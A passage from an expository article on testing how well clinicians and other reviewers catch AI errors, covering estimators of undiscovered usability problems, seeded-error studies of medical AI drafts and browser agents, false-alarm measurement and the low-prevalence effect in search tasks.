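Faulkner's results show a mild version of this. Her subsets of five users found 86% of the listed problems, which corresponds to p = 0.32. At that value, 15 users should miss 0.3% of the problems. Her subsets of 15 missed 3%, ten times as much, even though most of the listed problems were common.

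The gap matters more in a validation study, because earlier rounds of design testing should already have removed the common problems. If the manufacturer fixes all fifty common problems and introduces no new ones, the share of remaining problems that 15 new users will find falls from 63% to 26%. A figure from ordinary software therefore applies less to the final test as the design work improves.

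### Estimating what nobody found

Statisticians have tried to estimate the number of missing problems from the problems that did turn up. They start with a discovery matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each problem. A cell contains 1 if that participant met that problem and 0 if not. Vandewalle, Caron and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the number of usability problems affecting medical devices*, use a very small example with two users and three problems:

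| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| User B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Neither user met problem 3, so the team doesn't know it exists, and the team's matrix has only two columns. The simplest estimate of p, which Vandewalle and colleagues call naive, is the share of cells that contain a 1. It is 2/4, or 0.5, from the two visible columns, but would be 2/6, or 0.33, with the third. The missing columns contain only zeros, so leaving them out always makes the estimate too high, which makes the study look more complete than it is.

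In the product with 100 problems, 15 users would produce about 390 encounters spread over 63 observed problems. The naive p is 390/(15 × 63) = 0.41. The formula then gives a discovery rate of 99.97%, and the team concludes that the product has only 63 problems and that it has found them all.

**The Good-Turing correction.** Good and Turing studied how likely the next animal observed is to belong to an unrecorded species. If many recorded species have been seen only once, many more probably remain unseen. In 2001, Lewis applied this idea to usability testing by dividing the naive p by 1 plus the share of problems that only one user met. In the example, about 11 of the 63 visible problems would be met by only one user, so p falls to 0.41/1.18 = 0.35. With that value, the formula still gives 99.8% discovery. The correction lowers p but still uses the same p for every problem, which was the source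 of the error.

Lewis found that the corrected p was still too high. He averaged it with the result of a second correction, which subtracts 1/n because a problem is listed only if it affected at least one of the n users. This average is called double deflation. Lewis chose it because it worked best on a handful of software datasets, and Vandewalle and colleagues point out that no one can predict whether its estimate of p will be too high or too low.

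**Schmettow's zero-truncated model.** Schmettow looked at how many users met each problem. With 15 users the count for a listed problem can be anything from 1 to 15 but never 0, whereas an ordinary binomial distribution includes the zeros. In 2009 he therefore divided the probability of each count from 1 upwards by 1 − P(0), where P(0) is the probability that no user meets a problem, and fitted the result to the observed counts. The fitted P(0) then gives an estimate of the total:

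total problems = problems found / (1 − P(0))

If a team has found 60 problems and P(0) comes out at 0.4, the estimate is 100.

His full model also lets p differ from problem to problem. He assumes that the log-odds of meeting a problem, ln(p/(1 − p)), follow a bell curve across problems, with mean μ and spread σ estimated from the data, so p has a logit-normal distribution. A large σ means the product has some problems that nearly everyone meets and others that hardly anyone meets.

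**The Bayesian matrix method.** Vandewalle and colleagues keep Schmettow's bell curve but use the whole matrix, including which user met which problem, where he used only the column totals. Their method tries every possible total number of problems, m, from the number found up to a maximum the engineer chooses.

For each m, the method adds enough columns of zeros to give the matrix m columns, then calculates how probable such a matrix would be. Because the team cannot tell which of the m problems it has found, the calculation also counts the ways of assigning the visible columns to problems. In the small example with m = 3, there are six ways to assign the two visible columns. If p were the same for all problems, each would have probability p²(1 − p)⁴, for two encounters and four non-encounters, and the observed matrix would have probability 6p²(1 − p)⁴. A larger m adds more zeros, which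 lowers the probability of each arrangement, but also increases the number of arrangements. The estimate depends on the balance between these two effects.

The actual method gives each problem its own p, averages over the possible values of p, μ and σ, and then applies Bayes' theorem. It assumes beforehand that all totals up to the maximum are equally likely. This gives a probability for each total, which the team can use to get an estimate and an interval. The maximum has to be high, because the method cannot return a total above it.

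### How well the estimates work

Vandewalle and colleagues tested five methods on simulated studies in which they had set the true number of problems. They simulated 90 combinations of settings 20,000 times each, with 20, 50 or 100 problems, 15 to 50 participants, and various values of μ and σ. The table gives the range of each method's average error across the settings, and how often its 95% interval contained the true total.

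| Method | Error in the estimated total | Intervals containing the true total |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −33.2% to −0.2% | 17.9% |
| Good-Turing | −32.2% to −0.2% | 31.5% |
| Double deflation | −32.0% to +8.6% | 33.7% |
| Schmettow's model | −0.1% to +54.7% | 92% |
| Bayesian matrix | −8.5% to +14.7% | 94% |

A 95% confidence interval that contains the true value only 18% of the time would mislead anyone relying on it in a safety file. With 30 or more participants, the error of the matrix method shrank to between −5.1% and +1.2%. Schmettow's model tended to overestimate, which is the safer mistake. However, it failed to produce a fit in a third of cases, and the researchers discarded its estimates above 500 as unrealistic.

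The simulation favored the two better methods because the researchers drew the simulated problems from the logit-normal distribution that both methods assume. They acknowledge that no data confirm that real problems follow it. If a product has a cluster of very rare problems well apart from the rest, as in the example with 100 problems, the fitted bell curve may not extend far enough to include them.

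The researchers also applied the methods to real studies, where nobody knows the true number of problems. Two of these studies differ sharply. In one, 15 users tested an integrated office system. In the other, 34 intensive-care nurses and anaesthetists tried a prototype infusion pump, which delivers drugs into the bloodstream at a set rate. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| | Office system | Infusion pump |
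|---|---|---|
| Users | 15 | 34 |
| Problems found | 145 | 107 |
| Total, naive | 156 | 107 |
| Total, Good-Turing | 178 | 107 |
| Total, Schmettow's model | 449 (256–1,301) | 122 (110–136) |
| Total, Bayesian matrix | 382 (346–440) | 120 (112–143) |

The naive estimate was that the 15 users of the office system had found 93% of its problems. The matrix method gave 38%, and Schmettow's model gave 32%. Of the 145 problems found, 76 were each encountered by only one user, so it would be surprising if a sixteenth user had found nothing new.

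However, it would be unwise to rely on 382 or 449. Schmettow's model fitted a very low average p with a very wide spread, a combination that the simulations did not cover. The matrix method's interval is also suspiciously narrow for 15 users, since it excludes the other method's estimate, and Vandewalle and colleagues themselves warn that a tight interval from a small sample may only reflect overconfidence. The same 15 sessions in the office data are compatible both with a search that is nearly finished and with one that is barely more than a third complete.

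The infusion pump is the better guide for medical devices. After 34 users, more than twice the FDA's minimum, about 13 problems probably remained unseen. The average and spread that the matrix method fitted to the pump data imply that 15 users would have found roughly 76% of the problems, far below 97%. In their original report on the pump, *With how many users should you test a medical infusion pump?*, Schmettow, Vos and Schraagen (2013) likewise concluded that testing was less effective than much of the literature suggests and that larger samples seem to be needed. The manufacturer's team planned to redesign the pump after the test, so nobody found out how many problems the old version had.

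Vandewalle and colleagues recommend at least 20 participants in a validation study because even their method becomes unreliable with fewer, though they add that 20 is not a magic number either. They criticise the FDA for basing its 15 on a naive estimate. This criticism is slightly unfair, since the agency relied on Faulkner's subsets rather than the formula, but both approaches make the mistake of treating the list of problems found as the full list.

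None of these methods helps if nothing goes wrong in the validation study. The matrix is then empty, with no encounters to count and no problems seen only once, so any estimate would come entirely from the engineer's prior assumptions. The team is left with the upper bound of about 18% for 15 people, which applies to each problem that all 15 had a chance to meet.

### Deciding the sample size as the data arrive

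Borsci and colleagues argue in their 2014 paper that no number of users fixed in advance, whether five, 15 or 50, can guarantee a reliable test. In the Grounded Procedure they propose, the team tests a few people, enters the results in a discovery matrix, estimates p with several methods, and calculates the share of problems found so far. If the share is below a target, such as 97%, or if too many problems have affected only a few participants, the team recruits more people and repeats the calculation.

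They illustrate it with a blood-pressure monitor that 12 people had already tested, encountering 12 problems. The first five people encountered 11 of these, and the average estimate of completeness was then 96.6%, just short of the target. Four of the 11 had affected fewer than half the participants, which was another reason to continue. The sixth person encountered the twelfth problem and raised the estimate to 98.75%, so the team could have stopped there. The other six people found nothing more, and leaving them out would have saved half the £1,200 budget, assuming a cost of £100 per person.

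The procedure is useful because it makes the team look at its data before testing ends, but it can go wrong, as the example shows. Borsci and colleagues conclude from the full results that the chance of a further user finding a new problem is below 0.1%. Yet a problem that affects 1 user in 50 would have a 78% chance of affecting none of the 12 participants, in which case it would be missing from the matrix they used to calculate that figure. Their estimates of p also include the naive estimate and one that uses a version of the Good-Turing correction, and both kinds did badly in the later simulations.

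Stopping as soon as the estimate passes a target is also risky, because estimates from small samples fluctuate and will sometimes pass it by luck, so a team will tend to stop too early. Schmettow and colleagues saw a lot of fluctuation with the infusion pump, partly because the users differed so much from one another. In the late control strategy they propose, a team also monitors the study continuously towards a preset target, but uses Schmettow's model, which allows for unequal problems. For a safety-critical product, it would make sense to also set a minimum number of participants and to require the lower end of the interval for completeness, not only the estimate, to pass the target.

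*The Optimal Sample Size for Usability Testing, From the Manufacturer's Perspective* describes a different stopping rule, which compares the cost of each extra participant with the manufacturer's expected loss from use errors that the test would otherwise miss. In a real test of a needle-free adrenaline injector, data from the first 20 participants gave an optimal sample of 100, more than six times the FDA's minimum. The calculation counts only the manufacturer's losses, so a regulator who included harm to patients in full might want an even larger sample.

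### Lasting flaws and passing lapses

All these models count flaws that are present for every user until a designer fixes them, such as a stop button hidden behind a menu. One participant who cannot find the button is enough to reveal the flaw, and the team can then fix it for everybody. The share of problems discovered is therefore a reasonable measure of progress.

Some causes of oversight failure are flaws of this kind. A review screen might cut off the last paragraph of a long draft, or show the patient's message in one window and the medication list in another. Each flaw can be a column in a discovery matrix, and a test with 15 or 20 doctors has a fair chance of exposing those that affect many people.

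Attention lapses on some occasions and not others. A doctor who misses an omission and sends a dizzy patient the wrong advice at the end of a long afternoon might catch the same omission the next morning, and might or might not miss a similar one a week later. If the team records "doctor overlooks a missing instruction" as a problem, the model counts it as discovered after one lapse. But the team already knew that doctors sometimes overlook things and needs to know how often they do, which a count of distinct problems doesn't show.

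The alternative is to give every wrong draft its own column, but then there is no fixed total to estimate, because the AI can keep producing new ones. In a normal usability test, every participant attempts every critical task, so a zero means that the person had the chance to go wrong and did not. In a session with ordinary drafts, most zeros would mean that the doctor never saw that error. An estimator that treats both kinds of zero the same way will underestimate how often doctors miss the errors that few of them were shown.

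A team can still use a discovery matrix for the review screen if it separately counts how many wrong drafts each doctor saw and how many of those the doctor sent.

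## Putting AI errors into the test

A small study can directly measure how often people miss AI errors if testers deliberately put known errors, called seeded errors, into the work. Every participant then faces errors that an ordinary session would hardly ever contain. Two recent studies of medical AI each tested 20 physicians. In one, the physicians used a breast-cancer calculator on cases that contained no deliberately wrong result. The researchers found several faults in the interface but could not tell whether the physicians would have caught an AI error. In the other, 4 of 18 AI-drafted replies to patients contained errors, and each was missed by most of the physicians.

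### A validation study with no wrong output

NILS is a web calculator, not yet on the market, that estimates the probability that a woman's breast cancer has not spread to the lymph nodes in her armpit. Surgeons normally check this by removing the first nodes that drain the tumour, a procedure called sentinel lymph node biopsy. If the probability is above a preset cut-off, the physician can consider skipping the biopsy. The main aim of the validation study is to present evidence that the interface is safe, according to its entry in the public study registry ISRCTN, *Diagnosis of axillary lymph node status in primary breast cancer* (2024).

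Allfelt, Bendahl and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Human factors validation study of an artificial neural network‑based preoperative decision‑support tool*. Fifteen surgeons and five oncologists from four Swedish hospitals each worked through five invented patient cases. For each case, they entered the patient's data, ran the calculation, interpreted the graph and chose a clinical pathway, from "consider omitting" the biopsy to "definitely perform" it. They also had to reset the calculator between cases. A task met the acceptance criterion if at least 18 of the 20 physicians (90%) completed it.

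| Task | Physicians who passed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Reset the calculator | 17 each time |
| Enter clinical data | 19 to 20 |
| Enter mammography data | 19 to 20 |
| Enter biopsy data | 18 to 19 |
| Run the calculation | 17 for the first patient, then 18 |
| Choose a clinical pathway | 18 to 20 |

The first calculation and resetting the calculator each missed the criterion by one physician. The exact 95% confidence interval is 62% to 97% for 17 successes in 20 and 68% to 99% for 18, so the pass mark separates results that are statistically almost the same. The researchers justified their sample size with Faulkner's figures for the share of known problems that 20 users find.

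The study did find faults worth fixing. After each calculation the page jumped up to the graph, which left the reset button out of sight at the bottom. The graph had no axis labels, and a hurried reader could mistake the cut-off for the patient's own result. The most dangerous fault was that a physician scrolling down towards the "calculate" button could accidentally change the number in the last field. This was usually Ki67, a measure of how fast the tumour cells are dividing. One physician got a wrong value this way, and the calculator returned a wrong probability. The team redesigned the field so that scrolling no longer alters it, and tested the changes with six more people.

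None of this required the AI to be wrong, and none of the five cases was designed to make it wrong. The participant instructions on ISRCTN contain all five, and no case pairs a patient with a plausible but incorrect probability. The closest is the third case, a 22-year-old who was apparently too young for the calculator. Sixteen physicians had difficulty entering her clinical data, and the results list no calculation for her. All 20 still chose an acceptable pathway, but the instructions had warned them that NILS might not be able to calculate every case and told them which box to tick if so. The case did not test whether physicians would doubt an incorrect probability, which is much harder than handling a missing one.

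The study therefore could not measure overreliance. Participants were told that the test was about the calculator's usability, "not the clinical decision-making", and the researchers did not evaluate the suggested treatment decisions. Allfelt and colleagues nonetheless report that no participant showed mistrust of the underlying model, and they expect future users to trust it too. Perhaps they will, but physicians who would believe any number on the screen would also show no mistrust. One participant said they would always perform the biopsy for the most aggressive grade of tumour, which suggests that at least some would overrule the tool.

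Adding a wrong output would not be difficult, but the team would have to choose it carefully. The developers set the cut-off so that NILS wrongly classifies about 10% of patients who have cancer in their nodes, a rate clinicians already accept for the biopsy. If nothing in such a patient's data points to the error, no physician can catch it, and it would be unfair to count the miss as overreliance. The test therefore needs an error that physicians can detect from the information available to them. For example, the case notes could mention drug treatment before surgery, which makes a patient unsuitable for NILS, while the calculator shows a reassuringly high probability.

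### Four wrong drafts among eighteen

The patient-message study, which Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, had exactly this ingredient. Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, describe how 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. In each case, the physician could in principle have noticed the problem:

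| Error in the draft | Where the physician could find the evidence |
|---|---|
| A misspelt medication name | In the draft itself |
| Outdated COVID-19 vaccination advice | In current guidance |
| Possible signs of a blood clot not treated as urgent | In the patient's message |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, treated as a stomach bug | In the symptoms described |

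According to the clinical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians inadequately handled each error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% sent the erroneous drafts unedited, and that only five flagged the ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* puts the average miss rate at about two-thirds and reports that 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use.

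If 13 to 15 physicians missed each error and only seven to nine sent the draft unedited, at least four physicians per error edited the draft but left the mistake in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that a physician caught the error.

Twenty physicians were enough because the miss rate was so high. For 13 misses in 20, the exact 95% interval is wide, from 41% to 85%, but even a 41% miss rate would be too high for effective oversight. For the ketoacidosis, with 15 misses, the interval is 51% to 91%.

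With seeding, the physicians reviewed 80 wrong drafts and missed the errors in more than 50. If they had reviewed the same total number of drafts without seeding, and 1 in 200 had contained an error, they would have seen about two wrong drafts.

A study of this size can prove that oversight is bad much more easily than that it is good. If none of the 20 physicians had missed an error, the upper bound on the miss rate would still have been 13.9%.

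The result also doesn't show how often the product would fail in use. The physicians let errors through in roughly 15% of all the drafts they reviewed, but only because the researchers had put errors in 22% of them. If the AI made errors in 1 of 200 drafts in the clinic and physicians missed two-thirds of them, an error would get through in about 1 of 300 drafts.

That calculation assumes that physicians are as alert in the clinic as in the test, but the frequency of errors can change how people treat an AI. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in an experiment with 577 people that those who saw more errors used the AI less. The calculation also assumes that the four errors are typical of those the product makes.

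### Collecting real errors

The best source of seeded errors is the AI itself. A team can run the product on stored messages and have clinicians check the drafts. This requires no test participants and can continue for as long as the budget allows. If one draft in 200 contains an error, the team would need to check about 4,000 drafts to collect 20 errors.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot that could supply such a collection. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. They used it for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them. They sorted the errors into accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias, and scored each from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it.

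A set of errors collected this way will contain too many easy ones, because errors that the checkers overlook never enter it. Physicians in the later test will therefore look better at catching errors than they are. The best remedy is to know the right answer beforehand. In a second study, Biro and Ratwani had two pairs, each with a physician and a researcher playing the patient, read 11 scripted consultations aloud while two AI scribes took notes. Because the researchers had the scripts, they could compare each of the 44 draft notes with what the speakers had said. The notes contained 127 errors, and omissions were the most common type.

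If the AI errs once in 10,000 drafts, the team would have to check about 200,000 drafts to collect 20 errors, so it will probably seed errors by altering correct drafts instead. Seeded errors can be too easy to find. An inserted sentence may differ in style from the text around it, or a wrong dose may appear next to an explanation that fits only the right one. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a set of experiments in which AI models both wrote and reviewed client briefs, cites work by Kumar and colleagues showing that tests with seeded errors can overstate how often reviewers catch errors. The experiments were meant to check this by comparing seeded errors with natural ones, but the model made no natural errors in 140 briefs.

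A reasonable compromise is to use the AI's real mistakes, even those from an older version or on unusually hard messages, and to alter drafts only to add dangerous errors that the team expects but has not yet seen. The study report should give results for real and added errors separately.

### Sorting them by severity and visibility

The team needs a severity score, such as the 0-to-5 scale from the scribe pilot, because a missed emergency in a child should count for more than a misspelt drug name that any pharmacist would recognise. It also needs a measure of how visible each error is. Some errors are apparent from the draft alone, some can be found only if the doctor opens the chart, and some are omissions from the draft.

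The visibility of an error greatly affects whether reviewers catch it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four. Omissions may be even harder to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and the seven that every system missed were all omissions. Biro and Ratwani note that people also have difficulty catching omissions.

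In the message study, physicians missed all four errors at similar rates, so how visible an error was seems to have mattered little. With only 20 physicians, though, the study was too small to rank the errors, since 13 misses and 15 misses are statistically indistinguishable. Some physicians may also have noticed the misspelt drug name and thought it too trivial to fix.

The mix of errors in the test can greatly change the average miss rate. Suppose 90% of an AI's real errors are easy to spot, with a miss rate of 10%, and the remaining 10% are omissions, with a miss rate of 70%. In the clinic, doctors would miss 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 70% = 16% of the errors. A test with equal numbers of both kinds would give a miss rate of 40%. The team should still include many omissions, because they are probably more dangerous and their miss rate should be estimated more precisely. It then has to report the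 miss rate for each kind and weight the two by their real frequency to get an overall figure.

### Fixing in advance what counts as caught

Suppose a doctor receives the draft that tells a dizzy patient to continue reducing her steroid. The doctor deletes the sentence about the next dose but does not tell the patient to call the clinic. One scorer might count this as a catch, because the dangerous advice is gone, and another as a miss, because the patient could still come to harm. If the team decides how to score such cases after seeing the results, it can easily choose the answer that suits the product.

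For this draft, a sensible rule would be to count the error as caught if the reply tells the patient to call that day or the doctor arranges to phone her. Changes to tone would not count. The team could write a rule like this for each seeded error before the first session and have two clinicians apply it independently.

Results also depend on what the test measures. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compares earlier experiments by whether they measured scepticism, verification or reliance. These measures can give different results within a single study. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 44% of the planted errors, counting a low agreement score for the AI's rating as a catch. But they changed their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of the cases without one. A team that looked only at revised ratings would have concluded that the experts could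 hardly detect the planted errors.

Experiments on software agents have the further problem that the right answer may be debatable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an AI agent that operates a web browser for a person. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the second study, participants judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct, using three different summaries of what the agent had done. Each summary came with two wrong answers and one correct one. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

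| Summary of the agent's work | Wrong answers judged properly | Correct answers judged properly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the steps | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Text with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |

Participants could also answer that they had insufficient information. The researchers had planned to score every response as correct or incorrect, but during the study they realised that "insufficient" was a valid answer to several tasks. The first author decided which tasks these were before analysing the data. That was a fair repair, but only three responses separate each summary from the next, so a slightly different decision could have changed their order. Each summary also had its own set of tasks, and the checklist may simply have had the easier ones.

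Participants in this study who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A seeded error should therefore come with the same supporting material as a real one, including any false explanation. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did this by basing the summary on the agent's log without correcting it. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the summary also marked it as met.

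### Including correct outputs

If every draft in the test is wrong, a doctor who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Including correct drafts prevents this and lets the team measure false alarms, which are correct drafts that the doctor rejects or makes worse. Somebody has to confirm that these drafts are correct, because if one contains an unnoticed error, a doctor who catches it will be scored as raising a false alarm.

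Misses and false alarms need separate figures, as the third study of the browser agent illustrates. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the original. Twelve new participants judged four answers in each interface, two of them wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 73% with the old interface to 77% with the new one, which looks like a small improvement in oversight. But the published averages imply the following counts:

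| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Participants accepted 46% of the wrong answers with either interface, and the whole improvement in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. When participants found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface instead of 271. They were also more confident when they missed one, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The researchers suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed to this. Twelve people are too few to establish the size of these effects, but a team reporting only accuracy and speed would have presented the new interface as a success.

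A false-alarm rate that seems low in a test can also create a lot of unnecessary work in practice. *EduPanel*'s experts rejected 10% of the correct outputs and caught 44% of the errors. If doctors did the same with 1,000 drafts, five of them wrong, they would raise about 100 false alarms to catch two errors. Under time pressure, they would probably not keep this up for long.

Litvak's benchmark did not measure false alarms, so its best score, 71 of 100 errors caught, could come from a careful reviewer or from one that flags nearly everything. Any test of people that reports only the errors they caught has the same problem.

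### Comparing with unaided work

A high miss rate does not by itself prove that people relied too much on the AI, because they might have made the same mistake without it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had people answer difficult questions, including science problems, reading comprehension and judgements about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Some answered alone, and others first saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations. On 122 questions about which the AI was unsure, the researchers compared human accuracy according to whether the AI's own answer was right:

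| | People alone | People with AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

In the bottom row, the suggestions did not measurably harm accuracy. People who saw them adopted a suggestion 61% of the time and got three-quarters of the questions wrong, but people working alone got 81% wrong. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.2 points worse with the suggestions to 12.7 points better. Without the middle column, the same results would look like severe overreliance. Error rates were high because the questions were very hard for the participants, who were online workers and not experts.

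Xu and colleagues interpret the results as overreliance, because the suggestions helped significantly when the AI was right but not when it was wrong. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from these averages, since good suggestions should help more than bad ones even if people weigh both sensibly. Their examination of individual questions is better evidence. On some questions, most people answered correctly alone, but most of those who saw the AI's suggestions were misled.

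*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a contrasting experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Both groups evidently had the skill to rate most mammograms correctly, so overreliance is a much more plausible explanation here. Unaided readings of the same 12 mammograms would show whether those images were harder than the rest.

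In the message study, all 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so nobody knows how many would have recognised the child's ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. If doctors writing from scratch nearly always recognise it, the draft is distracting them and the team should change the product. If they also miss it often, a better interface will not be enough, and the hospital may need to send such messages to someone else. The patient is in danger either way, so a high miss rate among unaided doctors would not make the misses with AI drafts acceptable.

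Splitting 20 doctors into two groups of ten would leave little statistical power. A more efficient design is to have each doctor answer some messages alone and others from a draft, and to swap the two sets of messages for half of the doctors. No doctor should see the same message twice, because the first encounter could reveal the error.

### Errors nobody has thought of

A team can seed only errors it has seen or imagined. Suppose the AI confuses two patients whenever a mother writes about both of her children in one message. If the stored messages included no such case and nobody on the team thought of it, the test will not include it, no matter how many doctors take part.

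Testers can partly avoid this problem by letting the AI work live during the session. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, participants gave the browser agent three errands that the researchers knew to be troublesome, but the researchers did not script the errors. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare the prices of aquarium tickets. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained two.

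In the aquarium task, the agent made errors that would be difficult to invent. In six attempts it could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price, and only two of the 12 participants noticed.

In live sessions, participants face different errors, so the team cannot easily compare one participant with another. The team also has to check every result afterwards. The method worked here because the agent failed so often. With a more reliable AI, the team would have to choose tasks it expects the AI to struggle with.

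## Correcting for errors that are too frequent in the test

Seeding gives a small study enough AI errors to measure, but participants who see errors often may check more carefully than they would at work. In the patient-message study, 22% of the drafts were wrong. If a clinic's AI makes errors in 1 of every 200 drafts, the doctors in the test saw errors 44 times as often as they would in that clinic. A miss rate from such a test is probably too low, though the size of the effect varies between experiments and some results suggest the opposite. A team can avoid much of the problem by giving each participant a single error after a long run of correct outputs, but then it gets only one observation per person.

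### Why people miss rare targets

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A target can be a weapon in a bag, a tumour on a scan or a wrong draft. The best-known demonstration is an artificial baggage-screening task by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005). When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

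*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the pictures showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells, even though they knew the 10% figure in advance. A majority vote among seven students missed slightly more, because a vote only helps if most of the voters are right.

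One explanation is that the doctor's decision threshold shifts. A doctor has to decide how odd a draft must seem before opening the chart to check it. If nearly all the odd drafts turn out to be fine, it is reasonable to demand more evidence before checking. The doctor then misses more errors and raises fewer false alarms, but is just as able to tell good drafts from bad ones.

People may also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reviews eye-tracking studies in which searchers often never looked directly at the rare targets they missed. In the paper's own experiment, 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens, with a T on either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the screens, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most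 of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect. If the same is true of doctors, a short test session will hold their attention too well to reproduce the effect.

A reviewer might also check less because checking no longer pays. *Counting the Bandages* models this choice. Let q be the AI's error rate and κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. If the chance of not having found it falls exponentially, then after V minutes of checking, a share q·e^(−V/κ) of drafts still contains an undetected error. Finding one saves c − R minutes, where c is the later cost of an error that gets through and R is the cost of fixing it now. Another minute of checking stops being worthwhile when

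q·e^(−V/κ) = κ/(c − R)

The right-hand side does not depend on q. As long as checking is worthwhile, the reviewer lets through the same number of errors per draft however good the AI is, and so misses a larger share of errors when they are rarer. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the limit is 0.85% of drafts. In a test with 22% wrong drafts, this reviewer would miss about 4% of the errors. In a clinic where 0.5% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer would not check at all and would miss every error. A team that multiplied the clinic's error rate by the test's miss rate would predict one failure in about 5,200 drafts, but the actual rate would be one in 200.

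Few doctors will be this calculating, and the paper's only experiment used an AI model as the reviewer. When told that errors were a tenth as common in the drafts as they really were, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

### Rare kinds of error

Reviewers can be alert to errors in general and still miss an unusual kind. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs, who reported the data in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, point out that mammography also has some targets that are much rarer than others. About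 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, but architectural distortion, one sign of it, appears in fewer than 0.05%.

People can miss a type of target more often when it makes up a smaller share of all targets, even if the total number of targets stays the same. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and for anything belonging to certain categories. They missed 23% of the category targets when these made up half of all targets, and 37.5% when they made up a fifth. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports a similar pattern and concludes that adding other, unimportant targets is not a good way to reduce misses of rare ones.

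Omissions are dangerous, which is why the advice is to include many of them in the test. But if half of the seeded errors are missing instructions, doctors will soon learn to check for what a draft has left out, and they may miss fewer omissions than they would in the clinic.

### Mammograms in the clinic and in the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their normal work. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the screening queue of a practice with 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cancers in the queue from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

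| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible to people with this training.

A shifted threshold probably explains only part of the result. In the standard signal detection model, if the radiologists had only become more reluctant to flag cases, false alarms would have fallen from 27% to about 10% as misses rose from 12% to 30%. False alarms actually fell to 20%. Perhaps the radiologists also searched less thoroughly in the clinic, although with only 50 healthy cases the gap could be due to chance.

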